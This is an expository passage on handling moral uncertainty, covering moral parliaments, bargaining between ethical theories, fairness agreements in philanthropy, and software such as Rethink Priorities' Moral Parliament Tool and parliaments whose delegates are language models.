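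Newberry and Ord face the same question about how much a single motion in their parliament should cover. Kira could have the delegates vote on tonight's dinner, on her dinners in general, or on every choice she will ever make. Broader motions leave more room for compromise and make her choices more consistent, but they make it harder to work out what the delegates would decide.

Small motions can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another series she could have chosen. Suppose, for example, that she has equal credence in three theories and considers three projects one after another.

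| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Project B | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Project C | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| All three projects | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Two thirds of the delegates support each of the three projects, and in a vote on a single project the other third has nothing to offer them in return for rejecting it. The parliament therefore approves all three, although every delegate would prefer to reject them all. If the delegates could vote on the three together, they could agree to reject them.

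Newberry and Ord trace the problem to the fixed number of delegates, which keeps the parliament from taking into account that a small motion may matter far more on one theory than another. The problem disappears if the person convenes her parliament only once, to make a single decision about her whole life, but they consider that decision intractable. Even 20 independent yes-or-no choices make more than a million possible combinations, and nobody knows which choices she will face in 30 years.

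If the decisions are independent, a person can fix one exchange rate between the theories' scores and apply it to each decision separately. No other package of choices will then be better according to every theory. In Jenny's case, any rate between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1 selects the deal, so a rough guess is enough. But this is only a partial shortcut, because the right rate depends on all the decisions, including future ones. Newberry and Ord note that their dilemma is closely related to the one between narrow and broad variance voting.

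Their own answer is to convene the parliament when it seems intuitively appropriate, such as for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. This is sensible, but both of Jenny's choices fit that description, and it leaves open whether they belong to one motion or two. Vote trading works only between motions that are before the delegates at the same time, not between one they have already voted on and one that nobody has thought of yet.

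### Whatever she can decide now

Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose the size of a decision. They argue that because a theory of this kind is meant to help someone decide what to do, her options should be all the plans she can decide on at that moment, a view they call decisionism. Almost nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can decide on one of her four combinations. She should therefore consider them together, and when she does, the Moral Marketplace Theory recommends the deal.

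Without decisionism, their theory could permit any of the four combinations, including the one that scores −9 on both theories. The effect is more disturbing if Jenny has 60% credence in utilitarianism and follows the version of the theory that never randomises. She should then kill one person if she settles the choices separately, because each lottery favours the utilitarian option, but not if she settles them together, because both representatives prefer the deal.

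Decisionism gives the attractive answer, but it makes the answer depend on what a person can think about. If Jenny hears about the $1 million only after the emergency, she couldn't have considered the two choices together, so decisionism implies that she should have killed the person. She could avoid this by adopting a general policy in advance, such as "follow common sense about killing and utilitarianism about large gifts". But once general policies count as options, the decision grows to cover much of her life, and the difficulty of the omnibus decision returns. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't define what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, and they are only "cautiously optimistic" about the reply. It does rebut the charge that any choice of decision size must be arbitrary, but it leaves open how much effort a person should put into finding more decisions to bundle.

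### When every choice seems enormous

In Jenny's case, the utilitarian representative could give up something that mattered little to it. A longtermist might instead think that almost every choice has vast consequences, because almost everything we do affects the future. If a longtermist representative has nothing minor to give up, it might seem that trade would fail.

Trade can benefit both theories even when the longtermist theory has equally enormous stakes in every choice, as long as the near-term theory has more at stake in some choices than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has 50% credence in each theory and faces two choices on which the theories disagree. Each choice makes a difference of a trillion points on the longtermist theory, while on the near-term theory the first makes a difference of 1 point and the second a difference of 19. Settling each choice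 by a coin toss would give each theory half of its possible total in expectation. If the representatives bargain over both choices, with the coin tosses as the disagreement point (the outcome if they reach no deal), the Nash bargaining solution gives the longtermist representative the first choice and a 24% chance of winning the second. The longtermist theory then expects about 62% of its possible total, and the near-term theory about 72%.

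Replacing the trillion with a difference of 5 points in each choice would produce the same bargain. If the near-term theory also treated the two choices as equally important, the representatives could not improve on coin tosses. A theory that treats every decision as equally urgent keeps the influence its credence gives it, but its representative can't show that any one decision deserves special treatment. In a simple calculation with comparable units, the longtermist theory would instead win both choices by a huge margin.

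Budgets are harder to trade over than Jenny's choices, because both sides want the money. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed this in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that Open Philanthropy funds. A funder who has done most of what she can for chickens might reasonably turn to people, because a worldview that includes animals also gives weight to people. A longtermist will hardly ever have a similar reason to turn to near-term causes. If the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, even a small chance of protecting it beats the best near-term gift, and she can also save the money until a better chance comes along.

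How much is at stake for longtermism depends heavily on the facts. Cotra explained that the case for putting extinction risk first depends largely on the chance that humanity will settle space and become much safer. If people stay on Earth and the dangers continue, reducing the risk today matters less, because a later disaster may cancel the benefit. A longtermist representative who doesn't yet know which kind of world it is in can therefore trade away its share of the money in worlds where that money would achieve little.

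### Fairness agreements

Cotra called such deals "fairness agreements". She said that she was giving her own view and that colleagues would describe some of it differently. She thought Open Philanthropy could give all its money to the worldview with the most at stake, divide it among its worldviews by credence, or divide it as the worldviews' representatives would have agreed to before they knew the relevant facts. She favoured a mixture of all three.

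She imagined three people with different worldviews, each with a third of the money, who then wake up and discover what the world is like. Suppose they find that humanity is extremely safe and the greatest danger is a one in ten million chance of an asteroid killing everyone. It would seem unfair for the longtermist to keep her third, because she would gladly have promised it to the others in return for more money in a dangerous world. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested a starker case in which someone who cares about both people and animals wakes up in a world with no animals apart from humans.

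An example with invented numbers shows why both sides would agree to a trade. A longtermist and a near-term representative each have $50 million, and they think the risk of extinction is equally likely to turn out high or low. For the longtermist, $1 million does 10 units of good if the risk is high and 1 unit if it is low. For the near-term representative, it does 1 unit of good either way, measured on a separate scale.

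| | Longtermist's money if risk is high | Longtermist's money if risk is low | Expected good for longtermist | Expected good for near-term side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $50 million | $50 million | 275 | 50 |
| Agreement | $90 million | $0 | 450 | 55 |

Both representatives expect to do better by their own standards, and neither has to compare its units with the other's. The trade has the same structure as in Jenny's case, except that the representatives trade influence across possible worlds instead of across decisions.

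The agreement depends on the probabilities the representatives start with, and Cotra thought settling these was the hard part. A great many animals suffer on factory farms, but it isn't clear whether there are more or fewer than someone should have expected at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It is even harder to say whether the number of stars in the universe is surprising.

Behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be. Wiblin asked why the same device wouldn't work here. Cotra answered that Rawls's people all want a better life, whereas the worldviews measure good in different terms. She said they therefore need some expectation of how much good a dollar will usually do on each measure. One would need an expected range for the chance of saving the world per dollar, another for hens helped, and a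 third for years of human life saved. Variance voting needs similar information about how a theory's scores are spread.

She considered several starting points:

- The representatives could make their deal when large-scale philanthropy began, perhaps in the 1800s. Someone focused on global poverty might then have preferred to have more money around the middle of the twentieth century, when poverty was worse and donors could already reach people abroad, while the animal and longtermist representatives might have preferred to have it now.
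- Open Philanthropy could use what its own staff and GiveWell's expected when they started out, around 2010. If they were surprised by how cheaply they could help chickens, the animal-inclusive worldview should get more. This was close to Cotra's favourite.
- The representatives could make a deal now about facts they will learn later. If the risk from AI turned out to be larger or easier to reduce than they currently thought, the longtermist worldview would get more money.

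Wiblin objected that giving special status to what one organisation's staff believed in 2010 seems arbitrary, and Cotra accepted that the approach was messy. The third option mostly avoids this objection because the people who hold the expectations could make the agreement themselves, although it can't correct for anything they have already learned.

### Bargaining before the size of the universe is known

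Moving the starting point back to the beginning of the universe has a strange result. Suppose the representatives think the universe could be one of three sizes, and that the longtermist's money does good in proportion to the universe's size.

| Size of the universe | Probability | Size × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

If each side owns half the money whatever the size of the universe, the longtermist expects about 5,045 units of good. If she instead gives the near-term side all the money in the two smaller universes and keeps all of it in the largest, she expects 10,000 units, and the near-term side's expected share of the money rises from 50% to 99%. The Nash rule recommends this deal because both sides nearly double what they expect, but it leaves the longtermist with a 99% chance of getting nothing.

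Cotra argued that a longtermist reasoning from the beginning of time would make this bargain repeatedly, giving up nearly all her influence in every universe except the largest. Our universe is enormous, but it could have been larger, so she would probably have traded away her money here. Cotra compared this with the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble with infinite expected value because its prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

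The argument depends on the starting probabilities. If the chance of a larger universe falls faster than its size grows, most of the expected value could lie in universes about the size of ours, and the longtermist would have kept her money here. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these probabilities, so the argument can't determine how much a longtermist cause should get. Cotra used it only as a reason to take part of the budget away from longtermism. In her notes she suggested allocating about a quarter of the money by fairness agreements, and only part of that quarter by reasoning about the beginning of time.

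She considered the "outlier opportunities principle" an easier version of the same idea. Under this principle, a worldview should get extra money when its grantmakers find an opportunity far better than any they have seen before. They compare the opportunity with the organisation's actual record, so nobody has to guess what a representative would have expected before history began.

Wiblin said that a worldview could exploit this rule by having low standards. If it counted helping a single person as a spectacular success, its representative could always claim to be doing surprisingly well. Cotra agreed and said that deciding which worldviews to include is a separate step. Open Philanthropy excluded the view that charity begins at home, for example, because it was looking for impartial ways of helping others. She felt some sympathy for a worldview centred on economic growth and, more doubtfully,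 one centred on improving civic institutions. This step protects the agreements from abuse, but it requires someone to judge which views are reasonable before any bargaining, and that judgement can't be based on credence alone.

### Keeping a deal

In most of these bargains, one side makes its concession first. Suppose Jenny has to decide about the killing now and about the $1 million next year. The utilitarian representative gives way on the killing, so Jenny lets two people die. If the representatives then bargained over the money from scratch, they would toss a coin, and the average score on utilitarianism would be −0.5, which is worse than with no deal. A utilitarian representative who foresaw this would refuse to give way.

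We can stipulate that imaginary representatives make binding contracts, but Jenny has to carry the contracts out, and she may have changed her mind by next year. Under Lloyd's rule, she acts on the contract the representatives would have made if she had always had her present credences and evidence. If her credence in utilitarianism has fallen to 20%, the deal would still have been better for both representatives than separate lotteries, so she still has reason to fund the extinction-risk work. If it has fallen to 3%, the common-sense representative would never have agreed, and she should support the homeless. The utilitarian representative then gets nothing in return for its concession, but this seems acceptable because Jenny owes nothing to a theory she has almost completely abandoned.

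Lloyd's rule would also undo a fairness agreement. In the example with $100 million, the longtermist agrees to give up all her money if the risk turns out to be low. The representatives must then ask what they would have agreed to if they had always known the risk was low. The longtermist would have conceded nothing, so she keeps her $50 million. Likewise, if the risk is high, the near-term side would have had no reason to give up $40 million, so it keeps that money. Since both sides know this in advance, neither can expect to gain anything from the agreement.

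When new evidence arrives, a person therefore has to choose between keeping fairness agreements and following Lloyd's rule. Fairness agreements make both sides better off on average, but only if she honours them even after learning facts that make them a bad deal for one side. Lloyd's rule has her act on the best information she has, which means giving up those gains. A funder could combine the two approaches by keeping deals about facts but revising them when her credences in the worldviews change. This would preserve the gains in the table without binding her to values she no longer holds. In practice, facts and values are hard to separate because each of Open Philanthropy's worldviews contains both.

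The sides may also be reluctant to reopen the question. Wiblin imagined the representative of an animal-inclusive worldview that already gets a quarter of the budget. Getting the whole budget might do only twice as much good, since the best opportunities are already funded. If further research would give the worldview either the whole budget or nothing, its representative should support the research only if they think the chance of winning is more than 50%. Cotra thought this reasoning made sense from the worldview's own perspective, but found it odd for anyone to fear further careful thought.

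## Moral parliaments as working software, 2021 to 2026

Kira has to imagine what her delegates would agree to, and a funder who wants fairness agreements has to guess what a longtermist would have traded away. Since 2020, several groups have written programs that calculate the outcome instead. Before a program can run, someone has to set every score, default and threshold, including many that the philosophers left open.

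### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Instead of the usual single reward, they gave each moral theory its own, equal to each step's choiceworthiness according to that theory, and compared two rules for combining them. They presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2021.

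The software agent moves around a small grid while a trolley rolls towards a group of X people. It can stand on a switch that diverts the trolley towards someone else, and in some versions it can push a large man onto the track. Under utilitarianism, every harm counts, while under deontology, only the harms the agent causes count.

On the grid, how good a step is according to utilitarianism depends on what the agent does next, which deontology also influences. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore scored each step assuming that the compromise would keep governing the agent. Assuming instead that one theory would control all later steps would make the scores too optimistic.

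The first rule, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is different from the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory gets the same budget of votes, and its own learning program spends them for or against the available actions at each step. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

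In the simplest trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Neither theory had any reason to save votes, so the rule worked like My Favourite Theory. When the agent faced two trolley problems with a single vote budget, without knowing how many people the second would endanger, it became somewhat sensitive to the stakes, because votes saved on a minor choice could count for more later. This supports the 2014 suggestion that delegates should bargain before they know which decisions are coming.

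Another version offers a compromise, with these scores:

| | Push the large man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, because the theory with slightly more credence could outvote the other and get its preferred option. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the voting programs against randomly chosen opponents, so that neither theory could plan its votes around a known rival. After this change, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley.

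Their second rule, variance voting, gives every theory's scores the same spread, and it readily selected the compromise. For a single decision with ten people on the track, diverting wins under the table's scores whenever credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%.

Variance voting was also sensitive to stakes in the simplest problem, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over every situation the agent might meet, with different numbers of people on the track. The narrow version with two options is not sensitive to stakes.

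Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added an option to trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. Doomsday scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, and the agent never chooses it. Adding it still changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, for the same reason that the rat experiments changed Abdullah's grants. In a single decision with ten people on the track and one on the other line, the agent needs 77% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley, compared with 50% without the doomsday option. Ecoffet and Lehman could have deleted doomsday as a dominated option, but they saw no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. Nash voting passed the doomsday test.

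One clear case is enough to show that Nash voting can miss a compromise. Calling this a failure requires a further judgement, which Ecoffet and Lehman made when they defined a successful rule as one that diverts the trolley at similar credences. They did not claim that either rule was best.

The experiments also showed that Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable pattern during training, and Ecoffet and Lehman found that in some cases a stable pattern may be impossible. A rule of doing whatever happens in equilibrium gives no guidance when there is no equilibrium.

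They hoped for tests in richer environments and for agents that could revise their own credences, which the designer had fixed in these experiments. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which cites them, is about shaping moral credences. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward language models for decisions and keywords that fit utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. It acknowledges that keywords may not capture moral nuance.

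### How the Moral Parliament Tool works

*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) announced a website where anyone can fill a parliament and see how it would divide a charitable budget. Derek Shiller built the site with Arvo Muñoz Morán at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that researches how to do the most good with limited resources.

The delegates represent worldviews, which here combine a moral theory with other values and an attitude to risk. The user scores each worldview from 0 to 1 on the importance of items under five headings:

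- who benefits (humans, mammals and birds, fish, invertebrates);
- whether they are alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the future;
- whether the project creates good things or prevents bad ones;
- what makes a life or a situation good, such as pleasure, flourishing or justice;
- how much risk to accept.

The tool's Kantian, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values justice but not pleasure, and is highly averse to risk.

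The tool also comes with 19 invented projects. For each project, the user states what share of the benefits goes to each item and sets the project's scale, meaning the good it would do if it succeeded and one valued everything it did. To find a project's value on a worldview, the tool multiplies these shares by the worldview's importance scores and by the scale, and adjusts for the chances that the project does nothing, does far better than expected or backfires. Suppose 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to mammals and birds. Under the first heading alone, 90% of the project's scale counts on the Kantian worldview, and 95% counts on a worldview that gives mammals and birds half weight.

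This method builds in an intertheoretic comparison. Importance scores for all worldviews share one scale with a maximum of 1, so a worldview that values few things will tend to produce small numbers and have little influence when someone averages the scores. Someone who thinks this understates the importance of Kantian duties has to change the inputs.

By default, a project's value grows with the square root of its funding, so ten times the money does about 3.2 times the good. Returns therefore diminish more slowly than Karnofsky guessed they do for farm animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that, because returns diminish, My Favourite Theory usually spreads the money over several projects.

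The tool offers eight ways to turn these values into a budget. The last column below shows the result of each for an invented case in which 70% of delegates value only project A, 30% value only project B, and A is as good by its supporters' standards as B is by theirs.

| Method | What the tool does | Share for project A |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | 100% |
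| MEC | Picks the budget with the highest average value, weighted by delegates | 84% |
| Maximin | Picks the budget whose lowest value on any worldview is highest | 50% |
| Approval voting | Picks the budget that most delegates find good enough | Any share from 64% up |
| Ranked-choice voting | Drops the project with the fewest first-place votes until one has a majority | 100% |
| Borda | Funds the project with the highest Borda score | 100% |
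| Moral Marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share | 70% |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares and looks for deals that benefit everyone | 70% |

If returns did not diminish, MEC would give everything to A. If project B had ten times the scale, MEC would give A only 5%, while the marketplace and Nash bargaining would still give A 70%.

Approval voting depends on a threshold that the worldviews themselves don't determine. By default, delegates approve any budget that achieves at least 80% of what their ideal budget would. No budget satisfies both groups at that level, so the winning budgets are those approved by the 70%, and many of them tie. If the threshold were 50%, everyone would approve any budget that gave A between 25% and 75%.

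Rethink Priorities took its disagreement point for Nash bargaining from the Moral Marketplace Theory, partly because this choice suits organisations whose departments control their own money, though it says the choice suits individuals less well. It is mistaken in saying that multiplying gains brings back the problem of comparing theories, because rescaling one worldview's scores doesn't change the Nash solution.

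Deals are rare in the tool because every worldview has to benefit. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects no compromise on a project unless it is at least half as good as each side's favourite. For example, suppose two sides have $100 each, returns are constant, and neither side values the other's favourite. Pooling the $200 on a shared second choice then beats spending separately only if each side considers that choice more than half as good as its favourite. The tool also can't represent bargains over time. These include wagers about how the facts will turn out, like Cotra's fairness agreements, which Rethink Priorities thinks might be among the most common real bargains.

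### What the tool's makers found

Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, as a moral parliament. In a 2019 survey, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

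| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favours catastrophic risk projects |
| MEC | Funds shrimp welfare and AI projects |
| Ranked-choice voting | Gives everything to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spreads the money, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | Spread the money most widely, in very similar ways |

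The same general pattern appeared without diminishing returns, so the differences come mainly from the methods. Someone who knows exactly how her credence is divided could still get anything from a single project to a broad portfolio, depending on the method. A member of the team later said it was "really striking" how much the choice of method mattered (Rethink Priorities).

Factual assumptions mattered at least as much. The Cassandra Fund, an invented project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed, had a default scale more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. It still did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament that represented every worldview equally. When its scale was ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting did not.

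The fund's poor start was partly due to risk. If it had no chance of doing harm and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews would rank it first even at a fairly modest scale. Changing the scale makes no difference to a worldview that values only people alive now, so the effect on the budget depends on how much weight such worldviews have.

With a large enough scale, even Artists without Borders, the only arts project of its kind, came first on almost every worldview.

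Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order, so the rankings aren't independent evidence that the worldviews favour those projects. The team found it hard to agree on the numbers and warned that deontological views may not fit the format, because they may be more concerned with what is permissible than with how much value an act has. The choice of scales affects the comparison between methods less, since each method received the same numbers, but other numbers might have shrunk the differences between their results.

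### Narrower parliaments and real donations

Clatterbuck's *Navigating donation dilemmas* (October 2025) introduced a version of the moral parliament that users can adapt by editing a spreadsheet. One of its four examples rates global health charities with adjustable moral weights and includes effects on animals, which GiveWell leaves out. Another divides money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects when the user is unsure which of them can feel and which projects would work. A third, more speculative example concerns strategy for effective altruism.

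The fourth is about healthcare. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* gives equal numbers of delegates to six views, including a utilitarian one, a libertarian one that puts personal choice first, and the "rule of rescue", which favours people in immediate danger. When the parliament divides a budget for infectious disease, MEC gives just over half the money to vaccine projects, while maximin gives more to antiviral drugs, which two of the views strongly favour. Borda and ranked-choice voting both pick vaccine outreach.

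The methods disagree less here than over the nine charities, and one likely reason is that Clatterbuck set all the projects to roughly the same scale to isolate differences in values. A health service would have to use real estimates of scale, which could easily make the methods disagree more.

The original tool was hard for donors to use. In its funding request, *Moral Parliament Tool Extensions for Donor Advising*, Rethink Priorities explained that some donors might not know the moral principles involved and others might not be able to state their credences. It proposed a short quiz instead.

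Rethink Priorities released a quiz, Donor Compass, in May 2026, together with a fund that accepts real donations. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) described how the fund would divide donations among eight existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The model behind both products draws on the parliament tool. It defines several worldviews by their moral weights, attitudes to risk and concern for the future, gives each one a credence, and combines them with up to nine methods, including Nash bargaining. Donors of more than $500,000 can submit their own split.

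The fund uses several methods for handling moral uncertainty, so someone must decide how much each one counts. The split also assumes a total budget of $200 million, and a different total could change it because returns diminish at different rates in different funds.

The model also fixes the value of a year of human life at 1 on every worldview and measures animal suffering against it. Open Philanthropy pointed out in 2018 that this choice of unit favours animals when a funder averages across worldviews.

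A commenter on the announcement worried that the research team's backgrounds could bias the inputs, saying that half of its members had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. This evidence is thin, because the commenter had asked a chatbot to rank the team's interests. But the inputs are public, so critics can change them and compare results. Marcus A. Davis, the organisation's chief executive, acknowledged that the quiz simplifies the choice of animal weights and directed users with detailed views to its advanced mode. The fund has since made its first distribution to charities, and *Cross Cause Fund: Our First Distribution Round* calls the model a work in progress.

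### Language models as delegates

All the programs described so far need someone to enter scores. A language model can argue for a theory in ordinary words, so it might be able to serve as a delegate without scores. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed such a parliament in *Automated Parliaments*, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

Each delegate consists of three models. One writes an answer to a moral question, another edits the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest, and a third scores each answer from 0 to 1 for its fit with the theory. After every delegate has edited every answer, the system weights each delegate's scores by the credence in its theory and picks the answer with the highest total. The paper uses Newberry and Ord's lottery to explain why delegates would compromise, but this final step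 is MEC with scores capped at 1.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 human-scored examples, then asked them to score 20 new answers under each of the three theories. They compared these scores with those the same models gave without examples, using a single number for all three theories.

| Model | Error with one score | Error with three scores | Reduction |
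|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The error is the sum of the squared differences from the human scores. The comparison favours the parliament, because a single number can't match three different targets. In one example, lying to prevent harm scores 0 on deontology, 1 on utilitarianism and 0.3 on virtue ethics, and the best single number leaves an error of 0.53. The models with three scores were also given examples, so the test can't separate the benefit of the delegates from the benefit of the examples.

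Later systems let the models debate. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had two panels of six AI personas discuss who should get scarce ventilators. The panels shared four members. One added a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other added a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser. In principle this isolates the effect of membership, but each panel debated only once, so any difference could also come from chance variation between runs. Abrar (2025) replaced moral theories with agents for neuroscience, psychology, sociology and evolutionary biology, and had an arbiter combine their arguments. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of individual people instead of theories.

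In such systems, the debate itself may change the verdict. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of identical models became more utilitarian when they deliberated. If this also happened in a parliament, a user who gave utilitarianism 30% of the seats would get a decision in which it had more than 30% of the influence, even if no delegates traded votes.

Language models also differ in how leniently they judge people. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models judge 1,000 everyday conflicts in which someone asks whether they were at fault. In the first round, GPT-4.1 found the person not at fault in 79% of cases in one series of debates and 85% in the other, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66.1% of the conflicts, reached agreement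 within four rounds on another 24.5% and never agreed on the rest. The models were not assigned ethical theories to represent, but if a developer used one of them to speak for every theory, each delegate would probably share that model's leniency or strictness.

*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that models in its simulated policy debates tended to converge on the same option whatever values they had been told to represent. As a remedy, it tested using a different small model for each set of values, and compared these panels with single-model panels over 120 deliberations on two policy questions. On child welfare, the concentration of first choices on one option was 70.9% with a single model and 46.1% with different models. This is an improvement only if the new disagreements reflect the assigned values, and they could also come from differences in the models' training. A parliament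 of language models would also need to pass a test in which changing a delegate's theory changes its vote in the way the new theory requires.

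## Whose credences should set the shares

Moral parliaments, bargaining rules and proportional shares all start from credences in a set of ethical theories, and their results can be no better than those credences. A single person can use her own, but a family, charity or government first has to decide whose credences count and how to combine them.

Bostrom (2009) and Plant both use the decision-maker's present credences. Under Plant's division of resources, someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of charity would give away roughly a tenth of what she has. If she lowered her credence to 5%, she would give about half as much, so she has a motive to find Singer's arguments weak.

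### The credences a person ought to have

One remedy is to use the credences that a person's evidence supports, which MacAskill and colleagues call epistemic credences. Sepielli argues for this choice. MacAskill and colleagues take no side between epistemic and actual credences, but their reply to Harman's point about blame seems to favour epistemic ones. They agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he had been certain he was right. In their view, Susan, the doctor who splits the drug, deserves credit because she had considered all the available moral and factual evidence. She would deserve none if she had formed her credences on blind faith.

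Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, also distinguish actual from rational credences. They suggest that a high credence in a deeply racist view may be irrational, while many ways of dividing credence among deontology, libertarianism, consequentialism and other serious views are rational. Requiring credences to be rational therefore excludes the worst cases but does not fix the shares. If any credence in consequentialism from 20% to 50% is rational, Proportionality allows a donor to give consequentialist causes anything from a fifth to half of her budget, and she still has to use her own judgement to choose the amount.

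Shares could also be based on the views a donor would hold after long reflection. In 2018 Open Philanthropy suggested funding each worldview according to the probability that one would endorse it after such reflection. This probability can differ sharply from the credence one would then have in the worldview. Suppose a donor is sure that reflection would leave her 60% confident in one theory and 40% in another. If endorsing a theory means finding it the most likely, she is certain to endorse the first, which would then get the whole budget instead of 60%. She also has to predict the result of thinking she has not done, and, as with the parliament of idealised selves, different paths of reflection may lead to different views.

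### Credence and support

A theory's support is the number of people who hold it, which differs from anyone's credence in it. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that work on moral uncertainty concerns competing views within one agent and does not directly address how to respond to other people's confidence. Researchers often use support in place of credence, as Rethink Priorities did when it filled a parliament using a survey of the effective altruism movement.

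The share of people who accept a theory can differ from the probability that it is true, even when support is the only evidence. Suppose 60 people out of 100 accept theory 1 and 40 accept theory 2, one of the theories is true, and each person has a 60% chance of being right. If they all judged independently, each of the 20 extra supporters multiplies the odds in favour of theory 1 by 1.5, so it is over 99.9% likely to be true. If the 60 all copied one teacher and the 40 copied another, equally reliable, there are only two independent judgments, one for each theory, and theory 1 is 50% likely to be true despite having the same 60% support.

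Whether to set shares by support or by credence depends partly on the purpose. In *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson (2021) considers AI systems that must make decisions without moral consensus, and distinguishes political solutions, which aim at a fair compromise, from epistemic solutions, which aim at moral truth. Support seems the natural input for the first kind and credence for the second. In a later article with the same title, Robinson (2023) argues that the choice between political and epistemic solutions is best framed in terms of moral risk. A society might sensibly prefer a fair compromise if it thinks overriding its members is a greater danger than making a mistake together.

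Barrett and Schmidt think support matters on both grounds. A law is more likely to be wrong when a larger number of reasonable people object to it, especially if they judged independently. Enforcing it also does more damage to trust and shows disrespect to more people.

In *Accounting for Context*, Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil treat a theory's credence as the proportion of people who endorse it, but argue that support alone should not determine its weight. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. Saving the insulin has the better consequences only if the blockade lasts, which the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism less weight in assessing that option, even if most people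 are utilitarians.

Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that cutting a theory's weight for options it forecasts unreliably can reverse a unanimous verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory scores option A at 10 and option B at 9, and an equally popular theory scores them at 2 and 1. The first theory's forecast for A is unreliable, so its weight for A is cut to a tenth. Once the weights add up to 1 again, A scores 10 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.91 ≈ 2.7 and B scores 5, so B wins although both theories rank A higher. They defend such results as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But it may be better to correct the scores than the weights, because poor forecasting is a reason to doubt a theory's score for an option and has no bearing on whether the theory is true. The robot would then never reject an option for one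 that every theory, after correction, ranked lower.

### Combining several people's credences

Barrett and Schmidt mention that a whole society could be treated as an agent with its own credences, but leave open whose beliefs to include and how to combine them. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024) surveys several methods of combining them. Linear pooling averages people's credences. Multiplicative pooling multiplies them, for example by taking geometric means and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. A third approach represents the group by a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

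The choice of method can change which theory is ahead. Suppose one person has 0.9 credence in theory 1, two others each have 0.4, and all three put the rest in theory 2.

| Method | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 43% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 61% | 39% |
| Median | 40% | 60% |
| Counting favourites | 33% | 67% |

A range would run from 40% to 90% for theory 1, which is accurate but does not divide a budget.

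Averaging credences and counting favourite theories correspond to different ways of spending. Suppose three people have $100 each, and their credences in theory 1 are 90%, 40% and 40%. If each divides her own money by credence, theory 1 gets $90 + $40 + $40 = $170 out of $300, which matches the average. If each follows My Favourite Theory and gives all her money to the theory she finds most likely, theory 1 gets $100, which matches the head count. A head count treats a person who is 60% sure of theory 2 as if she were certain, so someone who rejects My Favourite Theory for one person has a reason to reject head counts for a group.

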